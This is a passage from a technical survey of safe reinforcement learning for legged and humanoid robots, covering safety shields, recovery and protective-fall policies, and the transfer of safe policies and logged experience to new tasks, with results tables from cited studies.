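The shield relies on the assumption that the quantity it protects changes only slightly in each step. Distance to an obstacle fits this assumption well. A robot moving at 1 metre per second gets at most 2 cm closer to a fixed obstacle in a fiftieth of a second, and on a floor with good grip it can brake within a few centimetres.

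Choosing a safety measure is harder when the goal is to prevent falls. Body height changes gradually, as the assumption requires, but it may still look safe after the robot can no longer recover. Foot grip gives an earlier warning, but the foot can go from sticking to sliding within one step. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* that a firm step and a slipping one may look almost identical at the moment of contact but end very differently.

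Kwon and colleagues typically predict only one or two steps ahead, or at most 0.04 seconds at 50 steps per second, because errors accumulate over longer predictions and each extra step takes more time. In Feng and colleagues' simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds, or about 29 control steps, passed between a confident prediction of failure and the torso hitting the ground. If the safety measure were contact between the torso and the ground, a two-step shield would reject no actions until the last two of those steps.

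The Digit filter predicts further ahead, since one footstep lasts 0.35 seconds, but its pendulum model leaves out slipping. Predicting further ahead with a function encoder would require accurate coefficients before the robot lost its grip. But gentle steps may not reveal a slippery floor, so the coefficients may not start to change until a foot slides. Kwon and colleagues also kept the hidden parameters fixed within each episode, so they did not test a robot crossing from a dry patch to a wet one while its margin was still based on errors from the dry floor.

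Feng and colleagues conclude that hand-designed barrier functions work well for limiting where parts of the robot may go but scale poorly to whole-body recovery. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) divides the work along these lines, with a filter that keeps each hand within 62 cm of the shoulder and a separate layer that controls the contact forces needed for balance.

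A barrier function should work better for motor overheating than for falling, because a stalled motor can take many minutes to overheat. If h were the motor's cutoff temperature minus its current temperature, it would shrink slowly enough for the robot to respond. A robot pushing a fixed cabinet also has an obvious safe action, which is to stop pushing. This method would need a reliable temperature estimate and a test on hardware.

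### When no candidate passes

If no action satisfies a barrier condition, the projection has no solution, and the engineer has to specify what the robot does instead. Like SQRL, Kwon and colleagues' shield falls back on the best of the sampled actions, even though that action's score is zero or negative.

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten actions sampled from the walking policy can work for a wheeled robot near an obstacle, where the best available action may be to brake or turn and a light contact may do little harm. It is less promising for a robot that has started to fall. The walking policy may rarely generate the wide step or arm movement needed for recovery, and ten samples also cover very little of the action space of a robot with 12 joints. The highest-scoring candidate may therefore be a slightly slower version of the same failing stride, even when a different movement would have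 prevented the fall.

Stopping can also be unsafe. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid would collapse if it cut power in an emergency. It needs a backup controller that keeps it balanced while bringing it to a safe position, and the controller must take over while recovery is still possible.

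## Handing control to a recovery or falling policy

Many systems have a second policy that returns the robot to safety or limits the damage when the walking policy has no safe action. A monitor, often a safety critic, estimates the risk at each step, and the program switches to the second policy when the risk passes a threshold.

### Switching too early or too late

A program that switches too early interrupts tasks that would have ended well, while one that switches too late leaves the second policy unable to help. The best risk threshold for switching depends on how much the second policy costs. If, for example, an uncontrolled fall causes 1,000 euros of damage and a controlled fall causes 100, starting a controlled fall is worthwhile only when the chance of an uncontrolled one is above 10%. If the second policy could instead always stop the robot safely, at a cost of 2 euros in lost time,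 it should take over at any risk above 0.2%.

False alarms are acceptable when a robot is pushing an unmovable object, because backing away takes only a few seconds. They are more serious on a slippery floor if they trigger a controlled fall, because a robot that was not about to fall ends up on the ground.

In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single switch is too coarse for fast movements. They trained three policies for humanoid robots doing flips: one completes the flip, one abandons it and lands on the feet, and one falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Two networks estimate the probability that the robot will avoid a fall in the near future, one if it continues the flip and one if it aborts. The robot continues while the first probability is above 0.2. Below that, it aborts if the second is above 0.87, and otherwise it starts a protective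 fall. Once it aborts, it cannot resume the flip, and once it starts a protective fall, it cannot switch back to either of the other policies.

A higher first threshold would give the abort policy more time but interrupt more flips that would have succeeded. Ju and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on stable episodes. They also found that the estimators had to be trained on the states in which each policy takes over. The choice of training states affected the switching decisions more than the network's design, memory and sensors combined.

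In simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid under the largest disturbances, the flip policy succeeded in 15% of trials and the robot hit its head in 62%. With the abort policy, the robot ended upright in 62% of trials and hit its head in 17%. With the falling policy, it hit its head in only 4% of trials, but its hands still hit the ground in 22%.

### Learning recovery from past failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train the monitor and the recovery policy on recorded failures before the robot starts its new task. The recordings must show ways of breaking the safety limit, but they don't need to show the task being done well. A person can stage them, or they can come from the robot's earlier tasks in the same environment. Reusing recordings from earlier tasks resembles the transfer of stored experience that Song and colleagues later proposed.

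The monitor is a safety critic much like the one in SQRL. If the critic's score for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, the robot takes an action from the recovery policy instead:

- if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, execute a_task
- otherwise, execute a_rec

Reinforcement learning trains the recovery policy to minimize Q_risk. The recovery policy keeps learning during the new task. Unlike in SQRL, the critic does too, so a new failure can correct a mistaken risk score.

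The task policy also has to learn that some of its proposals lead to an intervention. Suppose it proposes a fast turn and the recovery policy brakes instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the result under the proposed turn, so the task policy learns that proposing the turn makes the robot brake. If the result were stored under the braking action, the task policy would learn nothing about proposing the turn.

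Recovery RL was tested against five other methods on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In one, the robot learned to nudge a red block away from its neighbours before grasping it, so that the others stayed upright. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on a physical surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. None of these tasks required the robot to keep its balance.

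### Carrying a protective policy to a new task

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) focus mainly on preventing falls. They train a walking policy and a protective policy in a source task, then combine them in a target task with different physics. The protective policy receives a reward for every step the robot stays up and a small penalty for working against the task, for example by walking backwards. Its training starts from states that the walking policy reached with added noise, because those are the states in which it will have to take over.

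The monitor predicts how safe the robot will be if it follows the walking policy for one more step and then switches to the protective one. A value function for the protective policy alone would leave out that risky step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, replacing the monitor with such a value function cut the average reward from 1,701 to 1,081. On two sturdier robots, the replacement made little difference.

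A single threshold made the robot switch back and forth between the policies until it reached states unfamiliar to both. Yu and colleagues use two thresholds instead. The protective policy takes over when the safety score drops below the lower one and keeps control until the score rises above the higher one. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for instance, a score wavering around 0.5 would cause no switching.

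The search for the thresholds in the target task starts with the protective policy alone. The program lowers the first threshold slightly after each trial, giving the walking policy more control, until a trial is unsafe. It then does the same with the second threshold, so the search includes at most two unsafe trials.

Yu and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. Three moved to a different physics simulator, where actions were delayed and the robot's mass or the ground's bounciness varied. The fourth, a four-legged Unitree A1, trained on flat ground and then had to climb low steps with weaker motors. The table gives the average reward in the target task.

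| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy with domain randomisation | 402 | 290 | 1,000 | 475 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 966 | 193 | 626 | 361 |
| Protective transfer | 1,701 | 1,402 | 1,656 | 1,282 |
| Same policies, Bayesian threshold search | 2,093 | 1,537 | 1,947 | 1,616 |

Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose each new trial, found better thresholds but needed 7 to 10 unsafe trials on average. The cautious search avoided most of those unsafe trials but achieved somewhat lower reward.

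The limit of two unsafe trials applies only to the search for thresholds. Afterwards, nothing limits how often the robot falls with the chosen thresholds. The procedure, as Yu and colleagues list it, keeps the thresholds with the highest reward even if the robot fell when trying them.

The method also depends on the protective policy working better under new physics than the walking policy does. In the tests, the walking policy alone kept the three simpler robots safe for 15% to 30% of the maximum episode length, while the protective policy kept them safe for 75% to 100%. Yu and colleagues suggest that standing upright is less sensitive to changes in physics than walking fast.

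On ice, this is only partly true. A standing robot needs little sideways force, but a moving robot has to stop first. From 1 metre per second, stopping takes at least 0.13 seconds at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 3.4 seconds at 0.03. A protective policy that learned to stop quickly on a floor with good grip could make the feet slide on ice. The transfer tests did not vary the friction of the target floor.

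### Correcting the bias that interventions cause

Recovery RL can store results under the proposed action because it learns from stored experience. Doing the same with PPO distorts the update, because PPO assumes that the policy being trained produced the actions it learns from. If a walking policy proposes an unsafe step and the recovery policy prevents a fall, PPO may credit the unsafe step with the good result.

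Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, remove this bias by leaving the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update. In their method, the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region around upright standing. The region grows during training. The gradient, which tells the program how to change the walking policy's parameters θ, is

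∇J = E[ Σ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) × ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) × R ]

Here π_θ is the walking policy, R is the total reward for the episode, and the indicator 1(…) is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The recovery policy doesn't depend on θ, so its actions add no terms of their own to the gradient, but they still affect it through R.

Two additions help the walking policy learn near the edge of the safe region. The first calculates the value of a recovery from its outcome. If the robot returns to the safe region after 20 steps, in a state worth 50 points, the state where the recovery started is worth 0.99²⁰ × 50 ≈ 41 points at a discount of 0.99. The second trains the walking policy to imitate recovery actions, but only when the recovery succeeded.

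Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times on three simulated robots and counted the average number of falls per training run:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

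On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, constrained policy optimisation led to about as few falls as SafeExplorer but less than half the reward. The Recovery RL row comes from a version that Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt around PPO, so it is weak evidence of how the original performs.

When the count includes falls from the recovery policy's own training, SafeExplorer's reduction in falls relative to PPO drops from a factor of 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 on the Go1. An engineer could train the recovery policy in simulation, or reuse it for several tasks so that these falls happen only once. All the results come from simulation, and 830 falls would be far too many for most real robots.

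Correcting the bias was not enough by itself. On HalfCheetah, the corrected update without the two additions earned the lowest reward of any version. On Ant, where the recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, the selective imitation mattered most. Without it, at most two of ten training runs reached the target reward, compared with all ten for the full method. With inadequate recovery policies, another robot, Walker2D, fell about three times as often as with plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

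### Falling back when the camera is unreliable

A robot may also need a fallback when its sensors fail. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree Go2 to jump gaps and climb platforms using a depth camera, and to walk using only its joint and motion sensors when the images are too poor. The fallback is part of the same network. The simulation randomly removed the terrain information during training, so the policy learned to move with and without it.

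A second network turns the depth images into terrain features and estimates its uncertainty about them. A gate then passes the features to the policy or sets them to zero. It zeroes them when its reliability score falls below 0.5 and passes them again only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents the rapid switching that Yu and colleagues saw. The gate never partly suppresses the features, because the policy wasn't trained with partly suppressed ones.

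Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the system in simulation with badly corrupted images, running 100 episodes on each of five kinds of terrain. The robot succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes, compared with 73% to 96% without the gate and uncertainty estimate. A policy that always had terrain information during training failed every time. Their tests on the real robot included covering the camera, shining a flashlight into it and waving a mirror in front of it. In five trials per condition, the robot failed only on stairs with strong artificial motion blur, succeeding three times at 0.5 metres per second and twice at 1 metre per second.

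The fallback covers only ordinary walking, because a robot can't prepare for a gap it can't see. It also responds only to bad images, so the gate would stay open on a wet floor if the depth camera gave a clean image, which it may. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that the uncertainty estimate is not a calibrated probability of error, and that their artificial disturbances can't represent everything a robot will meet.

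### Predicting a fall in time

When a fall can't be prevented, a policy can still control how the robot lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fall predictor with a protective policy for the Unitree G1. The protective policy is inactive during normal walking and takes over when a fall is predicted.

The predictor is a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. It uses the robot's tilt, rotation speed, joint angles and joint speeds. Meng and colleagues trained it on simulated walks with sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays and altered robot physics. They generated 81,920 recordings and kept a fifth for validation.

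It is hard to label the exact moment when a fall becomes inevitable. For each fall, Meng and colleagues label the first two-thirds of the recording as safe and a short period just before impact as falling. They leave the uncertain part between them out of training. The length of the final period sets the balance between the two switching errors:

| Final period labelled as falling | Stable moments misclassified | Average warning before impact |
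|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

When no uncertain part was left out and everything after the first two-thirds was labelled as falling, the predictor gave a warning 1.22 seconds before impact but misclassified 4.1% of stable moments.

The predictor runs 50 times per second, so if its errors were independent, an error rate of 0.06% would make the robot drop to the ground about once every 33 seconds of stable walking. Errors probably cluster in unusual moments, and the predictor gave no false alarms in controlled push tests on the real robot. An engineer would still want to know how many false alarms it gives per hour of ordinary work.

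The labels also describe what happened under only one walking controller, and another controller might not have failed. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose where a damaged humanoid should put its hand on a nearby wall. A simulated 100 kg robot avoided more than 75% of the avoidable falls this way. Near a wall, SafeFall's predictor might therefore start a protective fall when a better recovery policy could have kept the robot standing. Making separate estimates for each policy, as Ju and colleagues' system does, reduces this problem for the policies the robot has.

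### Learning to fall with less damage

Meng and colleagues trained SafeFall's protective policy with PPO, first from random poses and then from states that the predictor had classified as unsafe. Its reward subtracts penalties for three kinds of load:

- contact forces on the body, beyond those from the robot's own weight
- forces passing through the joints
- external torques above each motor's rated limit

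The contact penalty multiplies forces by 1,000 on fragile parts such as the head and hands, by 1 on parts such as the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 on the torso, thighs and elbows. The penalty combines the average force over all contacts with the largest single force, so spreading the load lowers it.

The robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body landed first, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the ground. It also twisted its waist by 180 degrees, which a person can't do. Meng and colleagues simulated over 5,000 falls:

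| Response to the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 Nm | 99% |
| Damp the joints | 3,138 N | 304 Nm | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 Nm | 0.7% |

The headline reductions of 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque are relative to the robot that kept trying to walk. Compared with damped joints, which resist movement without aiming for a pose, the reductions are about 59% and 57%.

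On the real G1, Meng and colleagues tested pushes from several directions, a misstep off a 30 cm platform and a trip while running at 3 metres per second. They measured peak impulse (force added up over time) in 100-millisecond windows. It was 286 newton-seconds with SafeFall, 22.1% lower than the 367 with damped joints. The hardware test supports a benefit, but it is smaller than in the headline figures, which use a different measure.

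The protective policy transferred without further training to a second walking controller with a different gait, where it halved the peak contact force compared with damped joints. The predictor needed retraining because the new gait produced different movements before a fall. This suggests that a falling policy may be easier to reuse than the predictor that activates it.

SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Its simulated slips were sudden sideways pushes to the standing foot, and its protective policy was trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, so it did not learn to brace on ice. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) proposes a policy that uses vision to adapt both the fall and the recovery to the terrain.

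### Which parts should take the impact

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same type of robot but weighed damage differently. They point out that a break in any part takes a commercial robot out of service. Their reward therefore puts extra weight on protecting the torso and pelvis as well as the head, whereas SafeFall treats the torso as one of the best parts to land on. This difference affects how the robots fall, because each policy learns to minimise the damage its designers chose to count.

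In one study, a robot learned to spread its legs as it fell and to form a triangle with its arms, which distributes the impact over several joints. The study simulated 162 combinations of pushes, walking speeds and failed motors, with about 100 runs of each. The learned policy produced lower contact forces and less motion energy than switching off the motors, holding a fixed pose or continuing the original policy. The robot's joints hit their end stops somewhat harder than with the fixed pose, apparently because the robot used them to resist the fall.

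Shi and colleagues had earlier rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. The robot drove its arms straight into the ground, which earned the reward but would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

Switching off the motors was the worst response in Shi and colleagues' tests. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* likewise found that it led to the highest accelerations and joint forces. These results are evidence against the advice in *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) to reduce joint stiffness during a fall as a safe choice for any robot body.

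Padding can protect a robot even if the robot loses power or its predictor misses the fall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 metre, a 6 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kN. The unpadded robot broke after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards or jammed motors, while the padded robot survived more than thirty falls in a row. Padding also reduced the area of the robot's surface with pressures above 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres.

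The pads did not noticeably warm the motors during ten minutes of walking. Pushing a fixed object heats motors much more, and the pads have not yet been tested under that condition. They also leave the cameras and distance sensors exposed, so the robot still needs a policy that protects its head. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined padding with a falling policy by training the robot to land on thickly padded knees. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way of falling, so they started from recorded human falls.

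### Protecting people nearby

A fall that protects the robot can still hurt someone. SafeFall's reward doesn't penalise hitting a person, and its policy uses only body sensors, so it can't detect people nearby. The robot learns to twist and stretch out its arms as it falls, and could strike a bystander. A reward based on contact force could favour landing on a person, because a soft body cushions the robot better than a hard floor.

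*A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* treats limiting damage to a falling robot and protecting people nearby as separate aims. It cites one method for limiting damage to a humanoid and another in which a small NAO robot changes the direction of its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. Protecting people requires the robot to know where they are, and may mean a harder landing.

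Wang, Zhang and colleagues partly address this concern, since padding softens the impact for both the robot and whatever it hits. When they pushed the robot over, padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa. When its arm hit a punching bag, the peak fell from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa. They did not measure the risk of injury to a person, and a falling 42 kg robot could still injure someone even with padding. Safety standards for balancing robots have to address that risk separately from the cost of repairs.

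## Reusing a safe policy or past experience on a new task

A robot that has learned to move safely on one task may can reuse that knowledge on the next. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to patrol the aisles without hitting anything, and now has to deliver parcels to a packing table. The reward is new, but the floor, the shelves and the robot's body are the same. In this situation, SQRL carries over a safety critic. The robot could instead carry over its policy or its recorded experience, as Song and colleagues also proposed.

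### Continuing to train an old policy

The simplest method is to pre-train a policy on a related task and continue training it on the new one. *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) tested this in simulated hallways. During pre-training, the robot had to navigate past walls. In the target tasks, poles or moving human figures replaced the walls. Touching an obstacle incurred a cost, limited to the equivalent of 10 per 1,000-step episode. One robot, Point, could steer and drive directly, while the four-legged Doggo had to learn to walk. Both learned with SAC and a multiplier.

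| Robot and obstacles | Reward, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Reward, transferred | Cost, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

The four transferred policies in the table had no further training in the new hallway. Three stayed within the cost limit. The fourth, for Point among poles, had a cost of 1,000, equivalent to touching a pole at every step of a full episode. Knight and Achiam note that a robot that has never encountered round obstacles can get stuck between them. This is an example of negative transfer, in which old knowledge makes a robot perform worse than if it had learned from scratch.

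When Doggo continued training in the new hallways, its total cost was much lower than that of a robot learning from scratch. Knight and Achiam attribute this mostly to the similarity between the tasks. They also found that the policy needed the previous step's reward and cost as input. With this information, the robot learned to step back after touching something, whereas without it a small error in predicting costs could leave the robot leaning against a wall, like a robot pushing a fixed box.

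### A guide that learns without a task

Training a safe policy further on a new task can erase its safe behaviour. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, therefore keep the old policy unchanged as a guide and train a second policy, the student, for the new task. Their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), trains the guide with safety costs but no task reward, so one guide can serve many later tasks.

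A policy that only had to avoid costs could learn to stand still. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the guide for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions, while limiting its expected cost. When they removed the movement reward, the guide stayed safe but explored a smaller area, and the student took longer to learn the target task.

The guide has never seen a goal, so the program removes the goal from its observations in the target task. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets its cost limit in the source task also meets the limit in the target task under three conditions:

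- The robot can take the same actions in both tasks.
- The target task's cost limit is at least as high as the source task's.
- The information removed from the guide's observations makes no difference to future cost.

The parcel's destination meets the last condition if it doesn't affect the risk of hitting a shelf. The theorem applies only to the guide, so the student needs other protection while it learns.

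### How the student takes over

The student controls the robot at the start of each episode. After the first cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns extra reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take:

r_student = r + β log π_guide(a | s)

Here π_guide is the guide's policy and β is the multiplier for the cost limit. Suppose the guide would take a slow turn half the time and a fast turn 1% of the time. The fast turn scores about 7.8 points less than the slow one at β = 2, but only 0.4 points less at β = 0.1. While the student is unsafe, β is high and the student stays close to the guide. As it becomes safer, β falls and the student can deviate more from the guide. The student learned more slowly when the weight was fixed or shrank on a schedule.

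Learning from another policy's actions can make training unstable. The program therefore weights each recorded step by how likely the student was to take that action, relative to the policy that took it, and keeps the weight between 0.1 and 2.

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a simulator in which simple robots drive to a goal past hazards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The limit on unsafe interactions per episode was 5 in the environment with one fixed hazard, 8 in the one with four fixed hazards and four vases, and 25 in the one with eight hazards and a vase in new positions each time. Over ten training runs per environment, SaGui's average number of unsafe interactions per episode stayed within the limit throughout training. The only other method to achieve this, EGPO, had help from an expert policy that could already perform the target task.

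Without a guide, both constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and SAC with a multiplier broke the limit early in training in the two easier environments and never became safe in the hardest one. Pre-training them did not make them safer during training on the target task and sometimes made the final policy worse. This supports keeping the guide as a separate policy.

Yang and colleagues plot the costs as curves without listing violation counts. Their limits allow up to an average of 5, 8 or 25 unsafe interactions per episode, which may be acceptable for a wheeled robot that can drive out of a hazard zone. If a walking robot's first cost is a fall, switching after that cost would give the guide control of a robot already on the ground. The switch would need an earlier trigger, such as a small slip or the predicted risk that Protective Policy Transfer uses.

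### A dry-floor guide meets a wet patch

In an invented example, a guide for a walking robot learns on a dry floor, where the reward for movement favours 40 cm strides and the robot never slips. The target room has a wet patch 2 m long, and the limit is one slip per crossing. The guide takes five strides to cross the patch, each with a 60% chance of a slip, so it averages three slips. It was safe in the source task but breaks the limit here because its observations don't include the wetness of the floor.

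The student can see the patch and could cross it in ten 20 cm steps with only half a slip on average. But on a dry floor the guide takes a long stride 98% of the time and a short step 2% of the time, so the student loses points for each short step. SaGui's training also subtracts β times the expected cost. Ignoring discounting, the student's total penalties on the patch are:

| Way across | Penalty for slips | Penalty for departing from the guide | Total |
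|---|---|---|---|
| Five long strides | 3.0β | 0.1β | 3.1β |
| Ten short steps | 0.5β | 39.1β | 39.6β |

Because β multiplies both penalties, raising it can't make short steps the better choice. β rises as the student slips, which pulls the student more strongly towards the long strides that cause the slips. The student can learn to walk around the patch if there is a dry route, since 15 extra long strides add only about 0.3β to the penalty. If the patch runs from wall to wall, the guide teaches the student to cross it with long strides, which is the wrong gait.

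The engineer could prevent this by putting wet patches in the source task and letting the guide sense them. The guide would then have the information to predict slips wherever the patch was in the new room. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the source task may provide no useful safety information if the new task has different costs or puts the robot in different situations.

### Re-scoring old policies with successor features

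A robot with several old policies could choose among them for each new task. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, show how to estimate each policy's reward and cost on the new task without training it again. They assume that the physics stays the same and that every task's reward and cost are weighted sums of the same features φ:

r = φ · w_r and c = φ · w_c

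For a delivery robot, the features could be the number of deliveries and the number of footsteps on a wet floor. For each old policy, the program learns successor features ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes a given action and then follows that policy. The policy's future reward and cost are then

Q_r = ψ · w_r and Q_c = ψ · w_c

The successor features ψ depend on the policy and the physics, and the weights depend on the task. When only the task changes, the program can keep ψ and replace the weights.

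Suppose the robot has two policies for the room with the wet patch. The first crosses the patch and has discounted totals of 0.9 deliveries and 5 wet footsteps. The second goes round and has totals of 0.7 and 0. If a delivery earns 100 points, the policies earn 90 and 70 points, so going round is better when the multiplier λ exceeds 4 points per wet footstep. If a delivery earns 200 points in the new task, going round is better only when λ exceeds 8. A robot that kept λ at 5 from the old task would switch to crossing the patch.

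The program therefore needs a new λ for each task, which it can estimate from the old policies' values. It repeatedly finds the policy with the best score at the current λ and adjusts λ as in ordinary constrained training. The robot then takes the action with the highest score under any of the old policies i:

maximise over actions and policies: ψᵢ · w_r − λ ψᵢ · w_c

The robot can follow different policies in different parts of the room. But the estimate of λ relies on the assumption that some mixture of the old policies meets the limit. If every old policy crosses the wet patch, the program may have no safe option.

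Feng and colleagues tested this on a four-room grid world, a simulated two-jointed arm and a Safety Gym robot. The grid world had 128 tasks of 20,000 steps each, with different rewards for picking up objects. Their method generally had the fewest failures, and estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The algorithms that learned from scratch did much worse, but they had little time to learn. Each arm task lasted only 100,000 steps, while CPO needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy for the arm.

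Exploration caused most of the remaining failures in the grid world, where the robot took a random action 12% of the time. When the researchers stopped the random actions after 64 tasks, the failures almost disappeared.

The method works only with a fixed list of actions. With three settings for each of a walking robot's 12 joints, that list would contain 531,441 combinations, so the method is better suited to choosing a route than to controlling joints.

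### Recording how close the robot was to failure

Old experience includes early failures that a finished policy no longer produces. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use this experience to train a network that predicts how many steps remain before the robot reaches an unsafe state. After each episode, the program labels every state with the actual number of steps. If the robot never reached an unsafe state, the label is the network's maximum of 40 or 80 steps, depending on the task.

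Suppose a robot passes the same corner in four episodes and hits something three steps later in one of them. The network learns to predict a 25% probability of a collision in three steps and a 75% probability of no collision within the horizon. The policy receives these probabilities along with its ordinary observations. The labels come from several recent policies, so they cover more situations than the current policy would reach.

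Mani and colleagues designed their method to prevent early penalties from making a robot too cautious. In a grid world where entering water ended the episode with a penalty, an ordinary agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares and often failed to reach the goal. When they also gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, it could tell risky squares from safe ones and learned to reach the goal.

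They then added the learned predictions to several algorithms and trained each version five times. The results for CPO were:

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with safety representation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Turning a pen: final reward | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Driving: final success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
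| Reaching a goal: cost per 1,000 steps | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Reaching a goal: final reward | 6.25 | 11.63 |

Reward usually improved more than safety. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for the 47% driving success rate.

Mani and colleagues tested transfer by training the network on a task in which a Safety Gym robot pressed buttons, then using it on one in which the robot had to reach a goal. They used the same type of observation in both tasks, the distance to the nearest object in each direction and that object's type. A new CPO policy that used the old network unchanged learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. It ended up performing worse than a policy that used a network trained on the new task, because unsafe states occurred in different places in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the old network removed this disadvantage,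 and the policy still met the limit sooner than plain CPO.

The predictions don't cover failures beyond the horizon, and they don't distinguish a light contact from a serious collision. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) later tested the method on two sets of real driving data, with mixed results. On one, a multiplier-based algorithm earned 58.9% more reward with 6% more cost. CPO became too cautious on both, with lower cost but less reward and fewer successes. P3O improved most consistently, with lower costs and more successes on both.

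### Learning only from recorded experience

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on logged transitions, each containing a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. The robot can't fall during this training because it doesn't act.

The program can also recalculate the rewards in old recordings for a new task. If the patrol robot sometimes passed the packing table, those recordings can help it learn to deliver parcels there. The recorded costs remain valid if the physics, the definition of harm and the cost scale haven't changed.

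A typical form of the problem is the CMDP with an extra condition:

maximise Ĵ_R(π) subject to Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d, with π close to the logged behaviour

Here Ĵ_R and Ĵ_C are the policy's total reward and cost, estimated from the logs. The extra condition matters because these estimates are unreliable for actions the logs don't contain. If the robot has only taken strides of up to 30 cm, a network might predict it could take 60 cm strides without slipping. A robot that kept learning by trial would slip and correct the estimate, but one trained only on logs would discover the mistake only in use. Staying close to the logged behaviour reduces this risk but makes it harder to improve on the old policy.

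A related difficulty appeared when Yang and colleagues let only SaGui's guide collect data on the target task. The robot stayed within the cost limit, but the student did not learn a safe policy that performed the task well. The student couldn't try its own actions, although training wasn't fully offline because the guide kept collecting new data.

Learning what is unsafe is especially hard from logs that contain no failures. Suppose a robot crosses a dry room 1,000 times without falling. A network that predicts zero cost for every state and action fits these logs perfectly. In Mani and colleagues' method, every state would get the longest-horizon label, so the network could learn to classify every state as safe. The crossings show, with 95% confidence, that the old policy falls in less than about 0.3% of crossings under the same conditions, but not which other actions would cause a fall.

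The logs therefore need real or staged failures, as in Recovery RL.

### Choosing between a policy and data

A policy can control the robot from the first step of a new task, which data alone can't do. But it contains only the behaviour that was best for the old reward and costs. If an engineer later decides that hard contacts should have a higher cost than light ones, the old policy won't reflect that change. If the logs include contact force, the program can use them to recalculate the costs and train again.

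An old policy may also be too cautious for the new task. Suppose a SaGui guide learned to stay 1 m from every shelf, and the student has to reach one to earn 50 points. If the guide would take each of the student's last ten actions only 0.1% of the time, those actions add a penalty of about 69β, so approaching the shelf is worthwhile only once β falls below about 0.72. Because β falls while the student is safe, the guide delays learning but doesn't prevent it. If β were fixed at 1, the student would never have a reason to approach the shelf.

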